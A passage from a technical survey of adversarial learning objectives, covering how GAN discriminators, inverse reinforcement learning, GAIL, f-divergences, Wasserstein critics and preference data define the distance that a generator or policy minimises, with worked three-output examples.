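If Ω is negative entropy, r is log p. If Ω is half the sum of squared probabilities, r is p, which is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the three outputs. If Ω is constant, r is the same for every output. The reward at the end of training therefore depends on the generator's regulariser. For outputs that never occur in the data, the reward can be anything at or below the value the formula gives.

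Adding entropy to an ordinary GAN does not have the same effect. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues show that the best discriminator still depends only on the ratio p/q, because the entropy term does not involve the discriminator. When q = p, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so the discriminator is flat and cannot balance the entropy term. GAIL has the same problem, and its discriminator goes flat despite the entropy term. The plain gap avoids the problem because it is zero for every evaluator at q = p, which leaves r free to balance the entropy term.

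The energy-based GAN of Junbo Zhao and colleagues (2016) does not recover the data's energy either. Its discriminator gives each image an energy equal to an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it, and training raises the energy of generated images up to a margin m. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues found that once the generator matches the data, any energy between 0 and m is optimal for each image in the data.

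Experiments on two-dimensional data compared an ordinary GAN, a version with no regulariser and two versions with approximate entropy terms. The entropy had to be approximated because the generators were ordinary networks with no computable density. All four versions produced good samples, but the first two had flat discriminators, while the entropy versions recovered much of the shape of the data's density. Good samples are therefore poor evidence that the discriminator has learned a useful reward. One of the approximations failed badly on data with 90% of points in one cluster and 10% in another, giving the rarer cluster the higher reward. The other got this case right, and when trained on images of the handwritten digit 1, it ranked typical examples highest and very slanted or thick ones lowest.

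### Random environments need causal entropy

When the environment is random, the probability of a trajectory depends partly on chance. The model becomes

p_r(τ) ∝ p(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(r(τ)).

The discriminator can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities, because they appear in both the model and q and so cancel in D. The only part of q left in D is the policy's action probabilities. The maximum over q is a bigger problem, because it lets the generator change the environment's transition probabilities.

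Levine shows what this does to planning. Let V(s) be the value of a state, including future reward and entropy. The trajectory model values an action at

r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

where the average is over the next state s′. One very good outcome can dominate this expression even if it is unlikely. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 5, while a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and to one worth −10 otherwise. If the immediate rewards are zero, the gamble is worth −8 on average, but the trajectory model values it at about 7.7 and prefers it to the safe action. An IRL method that uses this model could misread a careful expert. To explain why the expert refuses the gamble, it might have to give the good outcome too low a reward.

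Maximum causal entropy IRL holds the dynamics fixed. The value of an action is then r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], and the entropy term becomes the causal entropy

Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

"Causal" means that each action depends only on what has happened so far, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Leaving out the transition entropy removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy", which would reward a policy for seeking out unpredictable parts of the environment. If the dynamics are deterministic, there is no such bonus, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019)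 notes that the causal and original methods are identical.

The problem is still a min-max game after this change. For a given reward, the generator's best response is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q is the corrected value of an action. When we sum log π along the expert's trajectories, the intermediate values cancel on average, leaving E_p[r] − E[V(s₁)], where the value of the starting state replaces log Z. This expression is both the value of the game once the generator has responded and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions.

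### When a learned reward transfers

One reason to learn a reward and not just a policy is that the reward may still be useful after the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adversarial training can produce such rewards. They first implemented the discriminator over whole trajectories, which Finn and colleagues had described only in theory. This discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the resulting policy scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert.

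Their method, adversarial IRL, classifies single steps instead:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π, so the entropy term appears as before. The proof is slightly weaker than the proof for whole trajectories, because the discriminator's gradient matches the IRL gradient only when the policy is optimal for the current f. The method scored 1,239 on the ant task, close to GAIL's score.

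At the optimum, D is ½, so f(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy. This equals the expert's advantage. The evaluator therefore retains some information, but the advantage already includes the consequences of each action in the training environment. If turning left leads to the goal during training, f will keep rewarding left turns even if a wall is later moved so that the agent must turn right.

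Demonstrations alone cannot remove this ambiguity. For any function Φ of the state, replacing the reward with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends. Researchers call this reward shaping. If a learned reward depends on the action, it can absorb Φ(s′) as a bonus for the action that used to lead to s′, and the bonus is wrong once that action leads elsewhere.

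Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They proved that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h the value function, each up to a constant. More generally, they showed that a state-only reward that explains the expert's policy gives the right policy under any other dynamics. This requires all states in the training environment to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails on a chessboard if every move takes the piece to a square of the other colour, because black and white squares are never linked. The learned reward could then be higher on one colour without affecting behaviour in training. Letting the piece stay in place would fix this.

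The experiments fit the theory. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour after the transitions changed, while a reward that also depended on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than random. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues learned a state-only reward from a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The policy learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, compared with −59 for a GAIL policy transferred from the healthy ant and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward.

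Transferring a learned reward to a new environment depends on the true reward being a function of the state alone, a condition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states. When transfer is not needed, restricting the learned reward to the state can lower performance. On the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. The choice of RL algorithm may matter too, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes choosing the algorithm for the new environment separately from the one used to learn the reward.

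## The target distribution: what the generator is compared with

In the gap E_p[r] − E_π[r], the target distribution p appears only as an average of scores, so an adversarial method needs nothing from p except samples. For an image GAN, a set of finished photographs is enough. Driving and writing happen one step at a time, which allows more kinds of comparison. Training can compare whole runs, the state-action pairs that occur in them (the occupancy measure), or only the actions an expert takes at given states. A teacher model offers more than a human expert, because it gives a probability for every possible next word. Preferred answers offer less, since they come from a model and a person has only picked the better of two. (In self-play, the comparison is with the model's own past outputs.)

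### Three imitation games

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by the state-action pairs they compare. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) explains the idea with a car learning to drive around a track. In the offline setting, an expert drives some laps and the car learns to copy the expert's action at each recorded state, which is behavioural cloning. In the online setting, the car also drives its own laps, and training compares them with the expert's. GAIL and maximum-entropy IRL work this way. In the interactive setting, the car drives and the expert then names the action they would have taken at each state the car reached. The DAgger algorithm repeats this and fits the policy to all the expert's answers so far.

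Each setting gives a min-max game, in which the policy π minimises a payoff and the evaluator r maximises it. Let E_p average over the expert's runs and E_π over the learner's, each T steps long. Let r(s, π) be the average score of π's actions in state s, and π_E the expert's policy. With signs chosen so that a higher score is better, the payoffs are:

Online: (1/T) (E_p[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)])

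Offline: (1/T) E_p[Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, π))]

Interactive: (1/T) E_π[Σₜ (r(sₜ, π_E) − r(sₜ, aₜ))]

The online payoff is the same gap as in the common objective, with the expert's occupancy measure as the target. The offline payoff compares the learner's actions with the expert's in states drawn from the expert's distribution. The interactive payoff compares them in states drawn from the learner's distribution, so its target changes whenever the policy changes that distribution. Because the common objective has a fixed target p, the interactive game fits it only while the distribution of states stays fixed.

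In the online game, r stands for a possible reward. In the other two games it stands for a possible action value Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. The reason is an identity called the performance difference lemma. If J(π) is a policy's expected total reward, then

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_p[Σₜ (Q_π(sₜ, aₜ) − Q_π(sₜ, π))] = E_π[Σₜ (Q_E(sₜ, π_E) − Q_E(sₜ, aₜ))],

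where Q_π assumes that the learner acts from then on and Q_E that the expert does. The left side is the imitation gap, the reward lost by using the learner instead of the expert. The other two expressions are T times the offline and interactive payoffs, with the true action values as r. The learner doesn't know these values, so the evaluator chooses the candidate that makes the gap look worst. Reducing the worst case puts a limit on the true gap.

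### What an error of one per cent can cost

Swamy and colleagues bound the imitation gap in terms of three numbers, assuming that each step earns a reward between −1 and 1. T is the number of steps. The error ε is the highest payoff any permitted evaluator can still reach after training, as a fraction of the largest payoff possible in that game. H, which here does not mean the entropy H(π), measures how recoverable mistakes are. It is an upper limit on the reward lost through one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

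| Game | What training needs | Order of the bound | Bound with constants | ε = 0.01, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Demonstrations | εT² | 2εT² | 200 |
| Online | Demonstrations and the environment | εT | 2εT | 2 |
| Interactive | The environment and an expert to query | εHT | εHT | H |

Total reward over 100 steps lies between −100 and 100, so two policies can differ by at most 200, and an offline error of 1% therefore guarantees nothing. The interactive bound is 5 on tasks where the expert can correct any mistake while losing at most 5 points, but where mistakes are permanent, H is about as large as T and the bound is again of order εT².

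The large losses that the offline bound allows can occur. Suppose the expert walks along a cliff for 100 steps. After one wrong action the walker falls and can't get back, losing one point for that step and each later one. A policy that makes the wrong move at the first step but copies the expert everywhere else along the edge disagrees with the expert at one state in 100, so its offline error is 0.01. When it runs, it falls at once and loses 100 points. Behavioural cloning is prone to this kind of compounding error.

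The online game gives the same policy an error of 1, the maximum, because the evaluator also scores the states at the bottom of the cliff. To reach an online error of 0.01, the policy can take the wrong first step in only one run out of 100, which loses one point on average. That policy has an offline error of 0.0001. In this example, the same value of ε is much harder to reach online than offline, so the table doesn't show that online training makes a learner 100 times better.

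Online training also has a harder search problem. If there are two actions per step and different action sequences never reach the same state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs of 100 steps, or about 10³⁰. If training fixes the states in advance, the learner faces 100 separate choices between two actions. In experiments on simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues found that behavioural cloning matched the expert once it had enough demonstrations. On one robot, Half-Cheetah, their online method needed far fewer demonstrations.

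### When errors do not compound

The offline bound takes an average error as given, so it doesn't show how much error behavioural cloning makes after a certain number of demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) answers this for the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. The log-probabilities of the expert's actions add up to the log-probability of the whole trajectory, apart from a term for the environment, so minimising this loss fits whole trajectories. If the learner can represent the expert's policy and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed depends on T only through the complexity of the set of policies.

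If each step can earn a point, their bound for a deterministic expert grows in proportion to T, provided the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Without further assumptions, even querying the expert cannot improve on this. The result is consistent with the cliff example, because every demonstration includes the correct first step, and a policy that never takes it has infinite log loss. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow as the runs got longer.

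A small model imitating a large one may not be able to represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with sequence length again. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. If the best policy the learner can represent is at distance d from the expert, minimising the log loss on sequences of length T may produce a policy at a distance of order Td. Any other objective that sums a loss over tokens has the same limitation. A min-max estimator can stay within a constant factor of d, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, even for a simple class of language models.

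Querying the expert also helps such a learner in another way. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns the interactive game into an algorithm called OVI. OVI learns the policy one step at a time, starting with the first, so the distribution of states at each step is fixed before the policy for that step changes. The learner only has to represent the expert's action values, which can be simpler than the expert's policy because the policy may include arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Viano and colleagues prove that offline methods cannot offer the same guarantee. In tests with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI beat behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's.

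Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make compounding error much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with T when the learned policy is simple, even in smooth and stable systems.

### Text: the same demonstrations under two divergences

A language model writes by choosing a token, which is a word or part of one, and adding it to the text so far. The state is the prompt plus the unfinished answer, so the chosen token fully determines the next state. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that this lets a language model learn by imitation without the real world or a simulator, which a robot would need to play the online game. The model can write complete answers at any time, and training can compare them with demonstrations without asking the expert for more.

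Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, but it also matches whole answers, because

KL(p‖π) = E_p[log p(y | x)] − E_p[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

and only the last term depends on π. Matching occupancy measures gives a slightly different loss. Since each state contains all the earlier tokens, the occupancy measure of a language model is a distribution over the beginnings of answers. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that minimising the KL divergence between occupancy measures gives early tokens more weight. In a three-token answer, the first token belongs to three beginnings, the second to two and the third to one, so their log-probabilities count in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.

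Adversarial imitation can use the same demonstrations to minimise KL(π‖p). This divergence depends on the value of p for answers the model has written, and the demonstrations don't provide that value. A discriminator therefore estimates log(p/π), and the model is trained to raise the average of this estimate over its own answers.

If the model can match the target, the choice between the two divergences affects only the path training takes to reach it. Otherwise, minimising KL(p‖π) spreads the model over everything in the target (mode covering), while minimising KL(π‖p) keeps it to realistic outputs but makes them less varied (mode seeking).

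Swamy's example is a driver who avoids a tree by swerving left half the time and right half the time. To put numbers on it, suppose the expert goes left, straight on and right with probabilities (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and the learner can represent only two policies:

| Learner's policy (left, straight, right) | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread around the middle (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.90 |
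| Mostly left (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.59 |

The mode-covering divergence is lower for the policy that hits the tree 40% of the time, because the other policy hardly ever reproduces the expert's swerves to the right. The mode-seeking divergence is lower for the other policy, which swerves left and hits the tree 8% of the time.

Mode seeking is less attractive when variety matters. *CoDMD* (2026) analyzes a target made of separate clusters when the generator can copy only one. A perfect copy of a cluster with weight w has KL(π‖p) = −log w, so copying the heaviest cluster minimizes the divergence. The divergence does not depend on how many other clusters the generator misses or what they contain.

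A teacher model makes the discriminator unnecessary, since either divergence can be computed at each token from the teacher's probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separates the choice of divergence from the choice of which model generates the answers. With a divergence between whole answers, the first choice determines the second, because KL(p‖π) is an average over the teacher's answers and KL(π‖p) is an average over the student's. A sum of token-level divergences allows any combination, including the interactive setting, in which the student generates the answer and the teacher provides its probabilities at each step. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student trained to convergence on token-level KL(p‖π) has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining divergence, so a student that doesn't fully match its teacher always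 has higher average entropy. Token-level KL(π‖p) usually lowers entropy, and in their experiments the direction of the divergence mattered more than which model generated the answers.

### Learning to be helpful from demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar tested whether demonstrations could replace preference data. They had GPT-4 write the demonstrations by answering prompts from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. This gave 42,700 answers for helpfulness and 25,600 for harmlessness, where the provider's content filter blocked many prompts. They trained GPT-2 for harmlessness and the two-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness, then scored the results with publicly available reward models.

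Fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced a model that scored higher than GPT-4 itself on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, where good answers vary more. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the difference to mode covering, which hurts performance less when there are only a few kinds of good answer.

They then wanted a reward from the same data. Full adversarial training seemed too unstable and compute-intensive, so they trained a classifier once and kept it fixed. With the original model's answers as negative examples, the fine-tuned model's answers worked better as positive examples than GPT-4's did. A classifier trained on GPT-4's answers can succeed by recognising their wording, which reveals little about quality. When the positive examples come from the fine-tuned model, an ideal classifier's log-odds are log(π_SFT/π₀), where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π₀ the original, so the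 reward is high for answers that fine-tuning has made more likely.

They generated several answers to each prompt and used this reward to select the highest-scoring one. With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected answers beat the fine-tuned model's answers in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 18%. They won 93% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 3%. Against answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, the answers selected with this reward won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness.

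Demonstrations can thus yield a reward about as useful as one from preferences, at least for these small models. The experiment is weaker evidence about mode seeking, because the classifier was not updated against a changing policy, so nothing in the procedure minimised KL(π‖p), and because picking the best of several answers helps by itself. GPT-4 also both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results.

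### When preferences only imply a target

Sun and van der Schaar also fine-tuned models on the preferred answers in the HH-RLHF data, as if they were demonstrations, but the improvement was negligible. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that preference data contain no samples from the distribution we want, only outputs from competing models and a ranking of each pair.

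The example with three outputs shows how far apart the two distributions can be. The model that writes the pairs produces A, B and C with probabilities q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A person's ideal proportions are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and they choose between two outputs in proportion to these numbers, so A beats B with probability 0.6/0.9. The preferred outputs then have the distribution (0.29, 0.36, 0.35). C is the worst output but still makes up over a third of the winners, partly because it is often paired with another C. No output can ever be more than twice as common among the winners as it is in the model's own output. Imitating the winners moves the model only a short way toward the person's ideal proportions.

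The comparisons contain more information than the winners alone. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if people choose in this way, which is the Bradley-Terry model, then exp(r) is proportional to p for the optimal reward model. This holds whichever model generated the pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. With enough comparisons, the reward model in the example would recover the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Preferences therefore imply a target distribution, but only under an assumption about how people choose.

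A different assumption about how people choose implies a different target. People might judge how much an answer improves on what the anchor policy π₀ usually writes, and choose in proportion to p/π₀. If the anchor policy is q, the same choices would then imply p = (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). We cannot determine from the comparisons which assumption is right.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can give odd results for long texts. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so the assumption could predict that a person whose ideal distribution contains only long sentences would prefer short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated such an annotator with a language model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the standard rule, it preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more in 97% of comparisons. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5%.

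A model trained on several people's combined choices can also learn to produce something none of them wants. In a simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee, and the data did not record who had made each choice. A model trained on the combined choices served lukewarm coffee. Similarly, when one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the model wrote many of medium length. Demonstrations from two such people would not have this problem, because their combined distribution would contain hot and iced coffee but nothing in between.

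When no single reward explains people's choices, the learned policy also depends on which answers they compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and treats the policy as the joint result of people's preferences, the anchor policy and the distribution that supplied the pairs. How the pairs are chosen can itself break the assumption. A common method generates N answers and pairs the best with a random one or the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry rewards generally cannot represent the resulting data exactly, because both answers in a pair come from the same set of candidates.

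## The evaluator: how its limits define the distance being minimised

The evaluator determines how training measures the distance between the generator and its target distribution. For a fixed generator π, the best evaluator reaches the value

d(p, π) = max over r of E_p[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r),

and the generator tries to lower this number, along with any regulariser of its own. Each evaluator penalty ψ gives a different d, so the choice of ψ is also a choice about which errors count most.

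The simplest limit allows any score between −½ and ½. The best evaluator then gives ½ to every output more common under p and −½ to every output more common under π. The resulting gap is the total variation distance, ½ Σₓ |p(x) − π(x)|. In the example with three outputs, where p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the current generator is q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), this distance is 0.4. A person who saw equal numbers of real and generated outputs could guess the source correctly at most 70% of the time, which is (1 + 0.4)/2.

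### From a convex function to a game

Total variation is one of the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through their density ratio:

D_f(p‖q) = Σₓ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Computing this directly requires both densities, but a GAN has only samples. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to train a generator on any f-divergence from samples alone, by extending a method that statisticians had used to estimate the divergence between two fixed distributions.

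The derivation applies convex duality to f itself: f(u) is the maximum over t of tu − f*(t), where the conjugate f*(t) is the maximum over u of tu − f(u). Setting u = p(x)/q(x) and multiplying by q(x) turns each output's contribution to the divergence into the maximum over t of t p(x) − f*(t) q(x). A function T that picks one value of t for each output may not pick the best one, so

D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)].

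The right side contains only averages, which we can estimate from samples. The two sides are equal when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)), the slope of the tangent to f at the density ratio. If f* is increasing over the values that T takes, setting r = f*(T) and ψ(r) = E_p[r − T] puts the right side in the common form.

For the original GAN, T is log D. Goodfellow and colleagues derive the best discriminator, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), by maximising p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D) at each output x, where the derivative p(x)/D − q(x)/(1 − D) has to be zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this discriminator with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate possible rule for deciding which of the two distributions a sample came from. Substituting it (0.75, 0.5 and 0.167 in the example) into the GAN loss gives

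V = 2 JS(p, q) − log 4.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. Here it is 0.125 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), which gives the value of −1.14 found earlier.

The table shows the best evaluator for five f-divergences, with u = p(x)/q(x). The scores are values of r, which the generator tries to raise.

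| Distance | f(u) | Score r | Scores of A, B, C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | ½ sign(u − 1) | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.4 |
| KL(p‖q) | u log u | u | 3, 1, 0.2 | 0.498 |
| KL(q‖p) | −log u | log u − 1 | 0.10, −1, −2.61 | 0.585 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ log((u + 1)/2) | 0.35, 0, −0.26 | 0.125 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | u² − 1 | 8, 0, −0.96 | 1.12 |

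All five divergences rank A first and C last. No convex f can reverse this order, because r = u f′(u) − f(u) never decreases as u increases. The divergences differ in the gaps between the scores. With KL(p‖q) and chi-squared, the gap between A and B is much larger than the gap between B and C, so the generator's main incentive is to produce what it has been missing. With KL(q‖p), the gap between B and C is larger, so the main incentive is to stop producing what the target rarely contains.

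The chi-squared divergence comes from a squared penalty on the evaluator. Its conjugate is f*(T) = T + T²/4, so the bound becomes

E_p[T] − E_q[T] − ¼ E_q[T²].

Scores can now be as large as the evaluator likes, but large scores on generated outputs are expensive. The best T is 2(u − 1), or (4, 0, −1.6) in the example. It opens a gap of 2.24 and pays a penalty of 1.12, which leaves 1.12. (Nowozin and colleagues' own table divides the squared differences by p, which would give 1.87, but their f requires division by q.)

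The least-squares GAN trains its discriminator by least squares to output one number for real samples and another for generated ones. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) explains that a classifier's usual loss barely moves a generated sample that already passes as real, even if it lies far from the data. If the discriminator's targets are 1 for real samples and −1 for generated ones, and the generator aims for 0, the best discriminator is (p − q)/(p + q). The distance is then, up to a constant factor, Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))²/(p(x) + q(x)), which is 0.467 in the example. Dividing by the sum of the densities keeps the distance finite even when the generator never produces some of the real outputs.

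### Limiting the slope

An f-divergence depends only on density ratios, so how similar two outputs are doesn't affect it. If A, B and C were images, the table would be the same whether C was a slightly blurred version of A or a picture of something else.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The target distribution is uniform on one segment, and the generator's distribution is uniform on the other. Whenever θ is not zero, the total variation distance is 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, so moving the generator from θ = 10 to θ = 0.1 changes none of these measures.

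The Wasserstein distance in this case is |θ|. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, it also equals the largest gap E_p[r] − E_π[r] over all functions r whose slope never exceeds one in magnitude (1-Lipschitz functions). If A, B and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, training has to move 0.4 of the probability from C to A, so the distance is 0.8. The scores (2, 1, 0) give a gap of 0.8. Moving C to position 10 raises the distance to 4 but leaves every number in the table unchanged.

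Real images seem to pose the same problem as the parallel lines. If a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image with thousands of pixels, its possible outputs form a thin surface in the space of all images. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite evidence that real images also concentrate near such a surface. They prove that the overlap between two such surfaces is almost always negligible, so some discriminator separates them perfectly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at log 2, however close the surfaces are. The perfect discriminator is also constant around almost every real and generated image, so it gives the generator no gradient. As a trained discriminator approaches the perfect one, the gradient of the original generator loss shrinks to zero.

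In one experiment, researchers trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero in every case, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples looked very good. It sometimes reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

A slope limit prevents the evaluator from going flat in this way. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training the critic (their name for the evaluator) close to its optimum, and used five critic steps for each generator step. In experiments with bedroom images, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the samples improved, which made it a useful measure of progress.

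*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) enforces the limit on the evaluator's slope by clipping each weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, which it calls "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out that clipping allows only some of the functions with a given maximum slope, and that this maximum depends on the network's architecture. The generator therefore minimises a distance defined by the clipped network, which may be quite different from the Wasserstein distance.

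### Named features and the duality behind GAIL

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used a much smaller set of evaluators in an early method for learning from an expert. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the reward must be a weighted sum w · f(s, a) of named features, but the weights can be negative and the weight vector has length at most one. The gap is then w · Δ, where Δ is the expert's average features minus the learner's. The gap is largest when w has length one and points along Δ, so the distance is the length of Δ and no evaluator needs training.

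Matching averages can leave large differences in behaviour. A driver who alternates between 40 and 80 kilometres an hour can have the same average speed as one who holds 60. In the three-output example, a feature equal to 1 for A and C and 0 for B averages 0.7 under both p and q. An evaluator that uses only this feature can't distinguish p from q, although the generator produces C five times too often. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, such differences don't matter, because policies with equal average features earn equal reward. A text discriminator that uses only the features of a fixed language model also can't detect differences that those features don't capture. In DPO, the evaluator is expressed in terms of the policy, so the limits of the policy network are also the evaluator's limits.

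Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explained how these choices fit together. They proved the classical form of the equivalence that Jarboui and Perchet later generalised: IRL with a convex penalty ψ, followed by RL with an entropy bonus, leads to the policy that minimises

d(ρ_E, ρ_π) − H(π),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy and d is the distance that ψ defines. Choosing a penalty on rewards is thus the same as choosing a distance between behaviours, and an algorithm can minimise that distance without solving the IRL problem first.

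The proof treats the problem as a game over occupancy measures instead of policies. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and any mixture of two valid measures is also valid. The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex in ρ_π, and the objective is concave in the reward. Minimising and maximising in either order therefore gives the same result, and the game has a saddle point. IRL finds the reward at this saddle point, and RL then finds the best response to that reward. Strict convexity allows only one best response, so the policy RL finds is the one that minimises the distance.

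The penalty makes a large difference to the result:

- If ψ is constant, nothing limits the gap, so the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The reward acts as a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair whose frequency has to match.
- If ψ is zero for a permitted set of rewards and infinite elsewhere, the result is apprenticeship learning over that set. With weights of length at most one, this is Abbeel and Ng's method plus an entropy term. Jarboui and Perchet note that such a limit is easy to enforce when the permitted set is convex, since each update can be projected back onto it.
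- If ψ is the GAN penalty E_p[r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ)], the distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, apart from a factor of two and a constant. This is GAIL.

GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward function, so in principle the evaluator can detect any difference in behaviour, and the distance reaches its minimum only when the policy matches the expert. (In the original paper, D is high for the policy's actions, the reverse of the convention here, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence omits the factors of one half.) Ho and Ermon's construction also works for other f-divergences. The duality remains a standard starting point, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it before turning to imitation among several agents.

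### Weak evaluators and memorised data

So far we have assumed that the evaluator can take exact averages over p. In practice it has only a finite set of examples, and a more powerful evaluator can then make the measured distance less accurate.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) compare two generators in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. One produces exactly the target distribution, a high-dimensional Gaussian, and the other reproduces only memorised training examples. The true Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target is zero for the first generator and log 2, the maximum, for the second. The order reverses when an unlimited evaluator works from samples. Fresh samples from the first generator share no point with the training set, so their distance from it is log 2, while the memorised examples are at a distance close to zero.

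The Wasserstein distance has the same problem. In this example the distance between the Gaussian and any training set of realistic size is at least 1.1. A slope limit gives the generator a useful gradient, but it does not prevent an evaluator from favouring memorisation.

Limiting the size of the evaluator makes the distance easier to estimate from examples. Arora and colleagues define the "neural net distance" as the largest gap between two distributions that any discriminator in a given class of networks can measure. If the networks have n parameters, about n/ε² examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the measured distance within ε of the true one. This is because a limited class contains only so many substantially different discriminators, and with enough data their average outputs are all accurate at once.

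This guarantee also means that a limited evaluator can miss a generator's lack of variety. If no discriminator in the class can distinguish that many examples from the full distribution, a generator that produces only those examples will also pass. Arora and colleagues point out that the neural net distance can be near zero even when the two distributions are very far apart. A small measured distance can therefore mean either that the generator is good or that the evaluator is weak, and the distance alone is not enough to tell which.

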